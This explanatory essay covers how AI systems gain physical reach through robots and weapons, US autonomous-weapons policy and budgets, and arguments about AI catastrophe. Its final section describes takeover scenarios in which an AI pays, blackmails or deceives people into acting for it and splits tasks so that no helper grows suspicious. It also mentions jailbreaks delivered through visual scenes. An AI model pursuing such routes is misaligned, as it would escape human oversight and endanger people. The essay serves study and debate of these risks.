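# Arming AI Systems and Connecting Them to Sensors and Machines: The Safety Arguments

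## What is physical reach, and how much of it can an AI system have?

Physical reach is the extent to which an AI system's outputs can change the physical world without a person carrying them out. A chatbot that explains how to shut a gas valve has practically none. The same chatbot with a software link to the valve's motor has some, and a model that steers an armed drone has much more. Large language models, which underlie today's chatbots, had almost no physical reach at first because they only produced text for people to read. Companies and armed forces are now giving them more. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note in *Embodied AI*, a survey of the field's risks, that machines with AI on board deliver packages, guard public spaces and look after people in elder-care homes. Armed forces are building AI into weapons and into the software that helps commanders choose what to strike.

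The safety arguments start from the observation that when an AI system controls a machine, an error or a malicious instruction can produce physical movement rather than just text on a screen, and that movement can injure someone before anyone has read the system's output. People disagree about how much this adds to the dangers of AI, and their dispute is hard to follow without some vocabulary from robotics and the military.

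### Sensing, deciding, acting

A machine that responds to its surroundings repeats a cycle. A sensor, such as a camera, microphone, radar or satellite, turns information about the world into data. A computer uses the data to select the next action. Engineers call this deciding, although in a thermostat it only means comparing two numbers. An actuator, such as a motor, valve, switch or weapon release, turns the resulting signal into a physical effect. The sensor then takes a new reading, which includes the effect of what the actuator just did. When the cycle runs without waiting for a person, it is a closed loop.

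Closed loops are old and mostly routine; a thermostat runs one. Modern AI changes the step between sensing and acting. A technician can check a thermostat's rule against every temperature it will ever meet, whereas a large model can respond to scenes and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This flexibility is the reason for using such a model, but it also means that nobody can list its mistakes in advance. The computer works from data about the world, which may be wrong. If the model mislabels an object in the camera image, a motor that works correctly will still carry out the wrong movement.

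A language model can control a machine in several ways. In the simplest, a person reads the model's advice and acts on it, as a repairman might with instructions for a boiler. The person does the physical work and also checks the advice.

An AI system can also control a machine through software commands. A developer gives the model a list of permitted commands, such as "open valve" followed by a percentage, and the model writes one of them in a fixed format. An ordinary program reads that text and passes it to the machine's controller. The developer chooses what goes on the list, and the program can reject a value outside the safe range, so much of the safety can depend on conventional code that engineers know how to test.

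The most direct route is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "Put the cup in the sink," and outputs commands for a robot's movements. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small chunk of text. Perlo and colleagues explain that vision-language-action models treat robot control as the same kind of prediction. Some of the tokens stand for movements, such as shifting the gripper a little to the left, lowering it or closing it. A program converts them into motor signals, the camera takes another picture, and the model predicts again. The model can go from instruction to movement without writing a plan that a supervisor could read.

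Embodied AI is a general term for AI that senses and acts through a physical machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Perlo and colleagues describe it as combining the body of an industrial robot with a chatbot's capacity to reason about unfamiliar situations, which most industrial robots have little of. They also concede that the term is partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics, which has decades of safety research behind it.

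### The ladder of reach

How much reach a system has depends first on what a person must still do before anything moves. The table lists four arrangements, from least reach to most, with the nearest category in US military policy in the last column. These matches are approximate and draw on Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and on the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress.

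| Rung | What the system does | What the person does | Usual name | Nearest US weapon category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Puts out text, a ranking or a marked-up picture | Decides, then carries out the action | Decision support | None |
| Approval | Prepares an action and waits | Approves or rejects each action | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervision | Acts unless someone stops it | Watches and can intervene | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
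| Closed loop with no person | Senses, acts and senses the result | Nothing after switching it on | Human out of the loop | Autonomous |

A supervised system also runs a closed loop in the engineering sense, but a person can interrupt it if they are paying attention and have time to act.

The same model can occupy any of the ladder's four rungs, depending on how people set it up. For example, according to Just Security, an Altius drone from the US arms company Anduril can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described a stricter practice in which the operator makes the final call on every target. The hardware would allow the drone to operate with only human supervision, or less, but procedure and design settings keep it at the approval rung. Presumably a later order could loosen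 those limits without requiring a new drone.

The level of human supervision can also change while a system is operating. Supervising a drone requires a radio link, so if jamming cuts the link and the drone carries on, it is unsupervised even if its manual classifies it as supervised. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian quadcopter attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but each drone had software that let it correct its flight path after losing the pilot's signal and detonate on impact.

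### One misread image, four outcomes

Suppose a camera monitors the fence of an ammunition depot and an AI model labels whatever passes. One evening a surveyor walks by with a folded tripod on her shoulder, and in the poor light the model labels the tripod a rocket launcher.

When the AI system can only give advice, it sends the guard the message "person with launcher, north fence." Nothing further happens until he acts. He picks up his binoculars and sees that the launcher is a tripod. Advice can still cause harm, because he could trust the message and shoot without looking, but he is able to check it first.

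Suppose the depot now has a remotely controlled gun, on the approval rung. The software aims it, draws a red box labelled "launcher" around the figure, and asks the guard to confirm. He must still press a button, but he is judging from the same bad picture that misled the model, and he sees the model's answer before he decides. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes his approval a weaker safeguard than it appears on an organisation chart.

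Under supervision, the gun fires after ten seconds unless the guard presses stop. If he happens to be looking at the south fence and doesn't press it, the surveyor dies. Under the approval rule, she would have lived because the gun would not have fired without his approval.

In a closed loop with no person, the gun fires. The next image shows a woman on the ground and two colleagues running towards her, one of them carrying a second tripod. The model labels that tripod too. The system is now basing its next action on a scene that its first action produced, and no one has yet discovered the original mistake.

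The expected number of wrongful shots is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of people who pass, *e* is the share whom the model misreads as armed, and *c* is the share of those misreadings that a person catches in time. With 10,000 passers-by a year and one misreading in a thousand, the model makes ten errors a year at every level of human control. If a guard must approve each shot and catches nine errors in ten, one wrongful shot remains. If he only supervises and catches half of them in time, five remain. With nobody there, *c* is zero and all ten errors lead to wrongful shots.

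The formula also provides the best argument for removing the guard. With no guard, a model that makes a tenth as many errors would produce one wrongful shot a year, the same as the poorer model with an attentive guard. This holds only if *e*, which developers measure in tests, stays the same in fog, in a new country or against an enemy who is trying to fool the camera. The guard is useful partly because he may catch errors that nobody thought to measure, though he is less useful when the pictures that confuse the model also confuse him.

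### What else sets the stakes

If the closed loop controlled a floodlight instead of a gun, the worst it could do is dazzle a surveyor. Danger therefore depends at least as much on what the system controls as on its place on the ladder.

An AI system's physical reach depends partly on how much force its actuators can exert. A robot arm whose motors can only push gently will not break anyone's ribs, whatever the model commands. But an actuator can also release forces much greater than its own, as when a small motor opens a sluice gate and lets out the water behind it.

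Deploying many copies of one model carries a risk that has no close parallel among human workers. Cameras running the same model at two hundred depots will tend to make the same mistake whenever they see a similar tripod in similar light, whereas two hundred human guards would make different mistakes on different evenings. An error that is rare at each depot can happen regularly across the fleet, and a faulty update reaches every camera at once.

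Physical harm is also harder to undo than a software failure. People who run software can test changes on a copy and restore a backup when something breaks, but they can't reverse a chemical spill or a surveyor's death that way. Even stopping, which is usually safe for a program, may be dangerous for a machine. A quadcopter that stops its motors in flight falls on whoever is underneath. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what a supervised machine should do when its stop button is pressed.

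Together, these considerations can reverse the order of the ladder. A warehouse robot that runs inside a locked cage without human involvement may well be safer than a program that proposes artillery targets to a tired officer, even though the officer approves each target.

### The autonomous weapon and its neighbours

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Directive 3000.09 of the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. The January 2023 version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. Many quotations use the 2012 wording, "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new text drops "human" but defines an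 operator as a person, so the meaning is much the same.

The definition depends on who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still search, track, rank the selected targets, time the shot and home in on its own. A fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous, although nobody steers it after launch, because a person chose its target. A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of a certain model. A munition that hunts for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous.

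Some cases are hard to classify. Just Security describes a commander who launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area and attack tanks one at a time, it is unclear whether a person or the software selected those targets.

The directive classes operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous under US policy, whatever its maker calls it. The directive does not require the stricter arrangement, a human in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official responsible for the directive as its revision began, complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement anyway. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy,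 but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point before that revision. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and, for many autonomous weapons, a senior review.

The definition doesn't mention AI. As the Congressional Research Service stresses, the categories depend on the operator's role and have little to do with how advanced the technology is. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars, which arguably made it autonomous in the Pentagon's sense long before large language models existed. The Russian V2U drone, which Ukrainian intelligence described in 2025, reportedly uses AI for every step from spotting a target to striking it.

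The directive calls a remotely piloted drone a remotely operated platform, meaning one that an operator actively controls from somewhere other than on board. Even if the pilot is on another continent, the drone is not an autonomous weapon when she picks the target and releases the missile, because a person has made the decision that the definition depends on. The same aircraft could become an autonomous weapon if new software took over the choice of targets.

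Decision-support systems are harder to classify. Such a system ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who makes the decision, and it may never control an actuator. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that sends a commander a list of proposed targets would seem to fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that this is a mistake and that the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right once software runs it. The argument has merit. If one program finds the target, another proposes the strike and an officer approves it in seconds, a definition that covers only the missile will miss most of what the software did. But a definition wide enough to cover the whole chain might also include ordinary mapping and intelligence tools, and then it would do little to distinguish weapon systems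 from other software.

These distinctions may change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. Other countries need not follow the American wording, because international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

### Why a chatbot test may not carry over to a robot

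Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but they mostly test it as software. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests miss abilities a model gains later from its surroundings. Some of these come from embodiment gain, the improvement in capability from connecting a model to sensors and actuators. For example, a chatbot that can describe how to carry a pan of boiling water gains the ability to carry one when it is connected to a suitable robot, even if its weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same.

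The risks change with the abilities. A chatbot that invents a fact misleads its reader. Perlo and colleagues describe the same fault in a vision-language-action model, which misidentifies an object in view and then produces a plausible but unsafe plan of action around it. Jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to ignore its safety training, also carry over to these models, and attackers have more ways to attempt them because they can arrange a visual scene as well as type a message. Testing a model with typed questions will not reveal a weakness that appears only when the instruction is on a sign in front of the camera.

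The wording of an instruction also leaves out much of what can make an action dangerous. "Put the glass on the table" would pass any text filter, but Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid robot that fails to realize that a full glass of milk will slide off a tilted table. Roboticists use the term "semantic safety" for a robot's grasp of which actions are dangerous in context, as distinct from limits on its speed and force. A model might correctly answer a written question about tilted tables and still fail to notice that the table in front of it is tilted. Training in simulation only partly helps, because models trained this way often behave differently in the real world, a problem known as the reality gap.

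Weapons are also harder to test because of what Goemans and colleagues call asset gain, the added capability a model gets from special assets that its developers and testers do not have, such as classified data or military hardware. A company can buy a robot arm to test its model on but probably cannot get a missile battery, so the people who know the model best may never see it in the setting where its errors would do the most harm.

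In a position paper, Goemans and colleagues define embodiment gain but do not measure how large it is, and they list it among effects that may become prominent in future. A model may also perform worse in a robot than on a screen, since a model that can describe how to fold a shirt may be unable to fold one. Experiments are needed to show how well current models control machines. Chatbot tests are still useful. If jailbreaks and invented facts carry over from the model to the robot, a model that fails a chatbot test is already a poor candidate for controlling one. Passing is weaker evidence about how the robot will behave, because the test did not include the camera, the motors or people nearby.

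## Why do armed forces and companies want to connect AI to weapons and machines?

Commanders want to connect AI models to weapons so they can act faster than an enemy and field more weapons than they have people to operate. Companies want robots for work that is dangerous or hard to hire people for. Both are pursuing these uses even though the models are hard to test. Much of what follows is about the American programme, because the United States has set out its military plans in unusual detail.

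### Speed, and what Maven does with it

A missile launcher may drive away within 15 minutes of being spotted by a satellite. If one analyst has to find it in the image, another work out its coordinates and a third look for an aircraft within range, the strike may come too late. Software that does the first two jobs and suggests an aircraft gives the officer in charge more time to think, or lets the strike happen sooner. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he had seen AI make sensing 10, 100 or 1,000 times faster, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. A range that wide is more an impression than a measurement, and the benefit varies with the target, since seconds matter far more when a drone is diving at a ship than when the target is a bridge.

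The best-known American system of this kind is Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to label vehicles and people in drone video with machine learning, because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The current version, the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir, takes in satellite images, drone video and other sensor feeds. Image-recognition models mark objects that look like vehicles, launchers or buildings. The software puts these detections on a shared map, where an officer can nominate one as a target and see which weapons could reach it. Once someone approves the strike, the order can go out through the same system, and analysts can use later images to judge the damage.

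Maven is a decision-support system, and people still approve the strikes, but it reduces the number of people who handle a target on its way from the sensor to the weapon. Previously, the analyst, the map specialist and the planner each had a reason to look at the target, and any of them might have noticed a mistake. If three people each catch half of the errors that reach them, one error in eight gets through, compared with half if only one person checks. (This assumes that the three judge independently, which colleagues who share the same view of the situation often don't.) More broadly, Annett and Giordano describe the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI as a reconfiguration of who makes decisions, in a commentary for the National Defense University.

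### Cheap weapons in large numbers

The main argument for cheap weapons is that they can cost far less than the missiles used to stop them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $6.1 billion for 1,429 Patriot interceptors for the Army, or about $4.3 million each. An attacker whose drones cost $40,000 apiece could send a hundred for less than the price of one interceptor. The defender would soon run short of missiles, even if every shot hit.

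American officials have drawn this lesson from their own recent wars as well as from Ukraine. US operations in 2026 exposed the "insufficient depth" of the country's munitions stocks, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the Pentagon's budget, told DefenseScoop (2026) that his own forces needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones "at cost and scale". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, would consider giving up some "exquisite" weapons, meaning very advanced and expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*.

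Pilots can steer cheap drones by remote control, as they do with many of the drones over Ukraine. Autonomy becomes attractive when a force has more drones than people to fly them. Suppose 500 attack drones reach their targets within ten minutes, and an officer needs thirty seconds to study each picture and approve the strike. The army would need twenty-five officers working without a pause. At six seconds per picture, five officers would be enough, but they would have little time to tell a rocket launcher from a surveyor's tripod. Without the approval step, one officer could launch all 500. Buying drones in bulk therefore creates pressure to loosen human control, even if nobody at the Pentagon intended it.

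### Jamming, casualties and precision

Jamming creates similar pressure. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link must abandon its attack and land or turn back, unless it can carry on alone. The Operation Spiderweb drones could carry on, and Russia's V2U reportedly needs no pilot. But both sides in Ukraine also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which an enemy can't jam and which requires no AI. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so jamming is still a good argument for autonomy on missions where a fibre won't work.

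Drones also keep soldiers away from the fighting. They account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and they let Ukraine strike with less risk to its aircrews. This is impressive evidence for drones but weaker evidence for autonomy, because the estimate doesn't separate drones that chose their own targets from those that a person steered all the way. However, leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may be readier to use force.

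The claim of greater precision has a sound technical basis. A weapon that tracks its target until impact can correct for wind and movement, so one small warhead may replace a barrage of shells. Engineers measure this precision by how close a weapon lands to its aim point. If the software mistakes a surveyor for a soldier, greater precision makes the weapon more likely to kill her.

### An "AI-first" force

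The main statement of American policy is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. In it, the department committed itself to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single leader and monthly progress reports. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for military contractors, reports that Hegseth issued two other memos that day and followed them with a speech on 12 January.

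Two of the seven projects relate most directly to connecting AI to weapons and machines. Swarm Forge brings elite military units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, models that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks, for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The other five cover simulation, turning intelligence about enemy technology into new weapons "in hours not years", deterrence, office work, and giving commercial AI models to the Pentagon's three million staff. Much of what "AI-first" covers therefore has little to do with autonomous weapons.

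The memo's rules on speed may matter more than its list of projects. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in statute, and he lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Projects' future funding will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. He also ordered that new contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", a condition the AI company Anthropic resisted.

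The memo sets the same thirty-day deadline for models used in battle management as for models that draft letters. Thirty days leaves little time to test a new model with military hardware, which hardly matters for drafting letters but does matter for battle management.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has eleven combatant commands, each of which runs military operations in a region or for a particular function. The new one would also have what Hegseth called "service-like authorities", meaning some of the control over people, money and purchasing that normally belongs to the Army, Navy and other services. He argued that Ukraine had shown the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).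 He thinks no single type of drone wins wars, so the people who buy weapons should work alongside those who use them and change designs as the fighting changes.

The command does not exist yet. Congress has to pass legislation for it, and the Pentagon's target date is 1 October 2027. Until then, an effort called Project Agincourt is to test teams that combine military operators and entrepreneurs. Its leaders are Owen West, who runs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* points out that nobody has yet said how the command will work with the services' existing autonomy programmes. These include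 semi-autonomous drones that the Air Force and Navy are developing to fly beside crewed fighters.

### How large is the budget?

News reports of the announcement, including The National's, compared a request of $54.6 billion for 2027 with $226 million for 2026. Both figures are for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office that took over an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. The comparison, which implies an increase of about 240-fold, is misleading.

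Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explained. The remaining $53.6 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by a simple majority. The Pentagon's budget overview calls that sum a "multi-year investment", so setting it against one year's spending exaggerates the growth. It also covers a good deal besides attack drones:

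| Part of the $53.6 billion | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | Machines for air, land and sea, and steady orders for their makers |
| Defence against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites and containers to supply autonomous systems under attack |
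| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets many machines work together |
| People and training | $4.3 billion | Operators, planners and exercises |

Without the defensive part, the total is $39.2 billion, the figure MeriTalk used for autonomous systems. Drone and counter-drone spending across the whole Pentagon comes to more than $74 billion, which ExecutiveGov described as triple the 2026 level. That tripling better shows how fast American drone spending would grow, because the 240-fold figure starts from the budget of one small office.

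Congress seems unlikely to provide the whole amount. In June 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group and called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. The Senate committee's bill followed in November with an additional $3 billion for the group, as MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported. By then Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). If one does pass, he wants it to be smaller and to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran have left in the defence budget. Still, even the House figure is more than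 four times what the group received in 2026. The two appropriations committees object mostly to the method of funding, and neither has proposed abandoning autonomous weapons.

### When does a rival's programme justify one's own?

Fear of rivals underlies the rest of the military case. Hegseth's memo calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what people intend. The memo gives no estimate of either risk. It also names no rival, although its classified annexes may do so. Candidates include China, whose 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as being on the horizon, and Russia, which has the V2U.

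A simple model can show when the race argument works. Suppose a country gains *a* by fielding AI weapons before its rival and loses *b* if the rival fields them first. Hurrying does harm *c*, which includes accidents, strikes on the wrong people and false alarms that start fights. Assume *b* is larger than *a*, because a defeat usually hurts more than an advantage helps. If both countries take the time to test their weapons, neither gains an advantage. The same is true if both hurry, but each then suffers *c*.

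If *c* is larger than *b*, hurrying is a mistake whatever the rival does. If *c* is smaller than *a*, each country will hurry whatever the other does, and both will end up worse off than if they had waited. The rival's choice matters only when *c* lies between *a* and *b*. Suppose *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 4. If the rival holds back, a country that hurries gains 2 but loses 4, so it is better to hold back too. If the rival hurries, holding back loses 6 and hurrying loses only 4, so the rival's programme does justify one's own. Both countries then lose 4, which they could have avoided if both had waited.

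Governments seldom know what a rival is doing, so they have to act on an estimate. In this model, hurrying is the better choice when the chance that the rival is hurrying exceeds (*c* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*), which is one half with these numbers. So two countries that would both rather wait can end up racing because each suspects the other of hurrying. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which what one country does for its own safety makes another feel less safe. A public promise of "Military AI Dominance" is the kind of evidence that would raise a rival's estimate.

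The argument holds most clearly for Ukraine. Russia is certainly hurrying, and Ukraine could cease to exist as a country if it falls behind. A Ukrainian commander who fields an imperfect drone this month may be making a sensible choice, even at some risk to his own troops.

The American case is harder to judge. According to the memo, the United States already leads its adversaries in military AI, so *b* would matter only if a few months of extra testing lost it that lead. Proponents can reply that a country fights with the weapons it has when the war begins, and that factories and trained operators take years to build up. The Senate committee's findings on munitions support them. But this is a much stronger reason to order drones and train operators early than to hurry the testing, which could go on while the factories are being built. Skipping tests also raises *c*, part of which falls on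 foreign civilians, whom a government may leave out of its calculation.

A country can also answer a rival's weapon without copying it. The obvious defence against a swarm of cheap attack drones is a large stock of cheap interceptors, which protect bases without giving the rival much new to fear. About 27% of the $53.6 billion request would go to defences of this kind. The race argument supports this part of the request best. It is weakest for weapons valued mainly for striking first, because each side's stock of them gives the other a reason to strike sooner.

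For both countries to wait, each would need a way to know that the other was waiting. Security experts in China and the United States have called for common limits on military AI, according to the Reuters report. Judging by the model, suspicion alone may keep governments hurrying until they can check that such limits are being followed.

### What civilian machines do now

Companies also compete, but their reasons for using AI in machines are more ordinary. A robot can inspect a tank full of toxic fumes without exposing a worker to them, and it can move boxes overnight when a warehouse is short of staff. Scientists would like laboratories that run experiments while they sleep. Driverless cars don't get drunk or tired. Care homes hope that machines will do some of the lifting.

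Robots have done repetitive factory work for decades. The robot foundation model is newer. It is a large model that developers train on many tasks so that they can adapt it to new jobs and different machines. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu (2026) contrasts this approach with traditional automated production lines, which engineers built around one product, so an improvement to one line rarely helped another. Liu argues that a shared model is commercially attractive because developers could reuse an improvement across many machines. A company that sells robots to a hundred warehouses could teach all those robots a new skill at once.

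Robots that run on general models are still largely in research, pilot projects or early commercial use, and Liu finds little direct data on how many are at work. The large numbers cited in discussions of robotics mostly describe older machines. Factories around the world had 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024, and China installed 295,045 that year, 54% of world demand. Almost all of these robots do narrow tasks that engineers set up in advance, so the figures show how many factories are used to working with robots but are weak evidence of how far AI has spread.

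Narrower AI systems have got much further. Mobile robots carry goods across warehouses while people pick, pack and check them. Waymo, a driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel, so each car is a closed loop on a public road. In industrial control, Google has let an AI system adjust the cooling of its data centres directly since 2018. The system reads thousands of sensors and picks new settings, while conventional software checks each command against fixed limits and human operators can take over. This arrangement is possible because engineers can define the safe range for a cooling plant, which would be much harder to do for a kitchen with a toddler in it.

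Automated laboratories fall somewhere in between. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California described the A-Lab, where robots mix and heat powders while software analyzes the results and chooses the next recipe. The closed loop worked, and the robots handled the powders well enough, but the system could not reliably identify what it had made. Other chemists doubted the software's analysis and disputed whether the lab had made any new materials.

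Liu expects general-purpose robots to spread slowly, however good the models become, because someone has to buy each machine, certify that it is safe, fit it into the site and maintain it. But once a site has suitable machines, a software update could quickly give them new abilities, so AI systems could do more in the physical world without anyone installing another robot.

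## Would an AI need physical reach to cause a catastrophe?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about how much robots and weapons have to do with it. Some think a capable enough system could do its worst with only an internet connection, in which case keeping it away from machines would achieve little. Others think it would be helpless without human workers until someone built machines to replace them. Both groups are usually talking about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has four premises:

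1. A capable AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend.
2. It has the means to affect the world on a large scale.
3. People cannot stop it.
4. It can do without people.

Physical reach has almost no bearing on the premise about aims, because connecting a model to a crane doesn't change its aims. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims down, and they cannot yet tell from those numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. "You don’t get what you train for," Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes and disputes.

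The other premises all depend partly on physical reach. Actuators let a system affect the world directly, armed machines could stop people from switching it off, and someone or something has to look after the power station that supplies its electricity. But not every catastrophe requires all four premises to be true.

| Outcome | Must people be unable to stop the system? | Must it do without people? | What physical reach would add |
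|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster that people survive and bring to an end | Only until it has done the damage | No | A quick route to harm, such as a fleet of armed drones |
| Lasting control over people who go on working | Yes | No | Force to make them work |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes, if it is to go on running | Robots for the power stations, mines and factories |

Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposes a milestone that matters most for extinction. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. On her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that AI systems would have to reach this stage before killing everyone, or they would soon shut down too. They could take control of the world earlier, though, and leave people doing the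 physical work. A system indifferent to its own survival could also kill everyone before becoming self-sufficient, destroying itself in the process.

### People as an AI's hands

In the best-known early scenarios, an AI starts by acting through a computer rather than through robots. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligent system (one far more capable than any human) that finds one person online it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving parcels and following instructions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought such arguments to a wide audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed manipulating people, hacking and making money among the skills that would let a system act on the world from inside a computer.

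Later versions of the argument don't assume a superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about them, and so should also worry about an equally large population of AI systems without bodies. A commenter on Understanding AI similarly argued that a model with human-level ability that worked hundreds of times faster than a person and never got tired could surely find a way to earn money and pay people to act for it.

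Much of the physical work that an AI system arranged through people would look ordinary. Couriers, electricians and laboratory contractors already work for clients they have never met, and an AI system that managed a company could openly give the staff instructions. Such a system is on the lowest rung of the ladder of reach because people carry out every action, but it can still get them to move things.

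Keeping AI away from weapons could help prevent extinction even if a sufficiently capable system could acquire them on its own. A model too weak to get a drone fleet for itself might still be able to keep one if an army had already put it in charge. Giving it the fleet lowers the level of capability at which it becomes dangerous, and developers may reach that level years sooner. Some people argue that withholding weapons would do nothing to prevent extinction, because an armed system that people could eventually stop was never capable of ending humanity, and one they couldn't stop could have acquired weapons without help. This argument leaves out models that are too weak to acquire weapons but might be able to keep them.

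The best reply to this position is that recruiting people is harder than it sounds. One commenter in the same Understanding AI discussion argued that people are easiest to persuade face to face and when they trust the speaker, whereas an AI has no face and starts with no friends. If a stranger began asking a company's employees oddly specific questions, they would probably tell each other. Another commenter replied that large organisations fall for fraudulent emails all the time. The point about trust is also weaker for a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year than for a stranger's email.

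The number of helpers matters as well. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of realising that something is wrong and reporting it to someone who acts. If they judge independently, the chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each helper:

| Helpers | Chance that nobody raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 23,000 |

The AI would be more likely to succeed if it divided up the work so that nobody saw enough to become suspicious, and less likely if the work was obviously sinister. Paying or deceiving people seems a plausible way to carry out a single attack, but a poor way to run power stations and mines in secret. An AI that had already taken control wouldn't need secrecy, but it would need a way to keep people working for it.

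### Power stations, chip factories and repairs

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, accepts much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. He thinks people should take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees that developers can't design models to follow human values predictably. He thinks the weakest step is the claim that a superhuman system would gain enough power over the physical world to kill everyone.

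One of Lee's reasons is that intelligence can't replace experiments. Understanding AI argues that living things, battles and elections are too complicated for anyone to predict in full, however clever, so a superhuman system would still have to test its ideas and would often be surprised. It would also begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, which would not give theirs up willingly. Lee points to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, who built the first nuclear weapons. Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman stayed in charge, because only the government could mobilise the resources to enrich uranium. The comparison is imperfect, since none of the physicists was trying to seize power. People could also ask a rival company's model for advice if one company's model turned against them.

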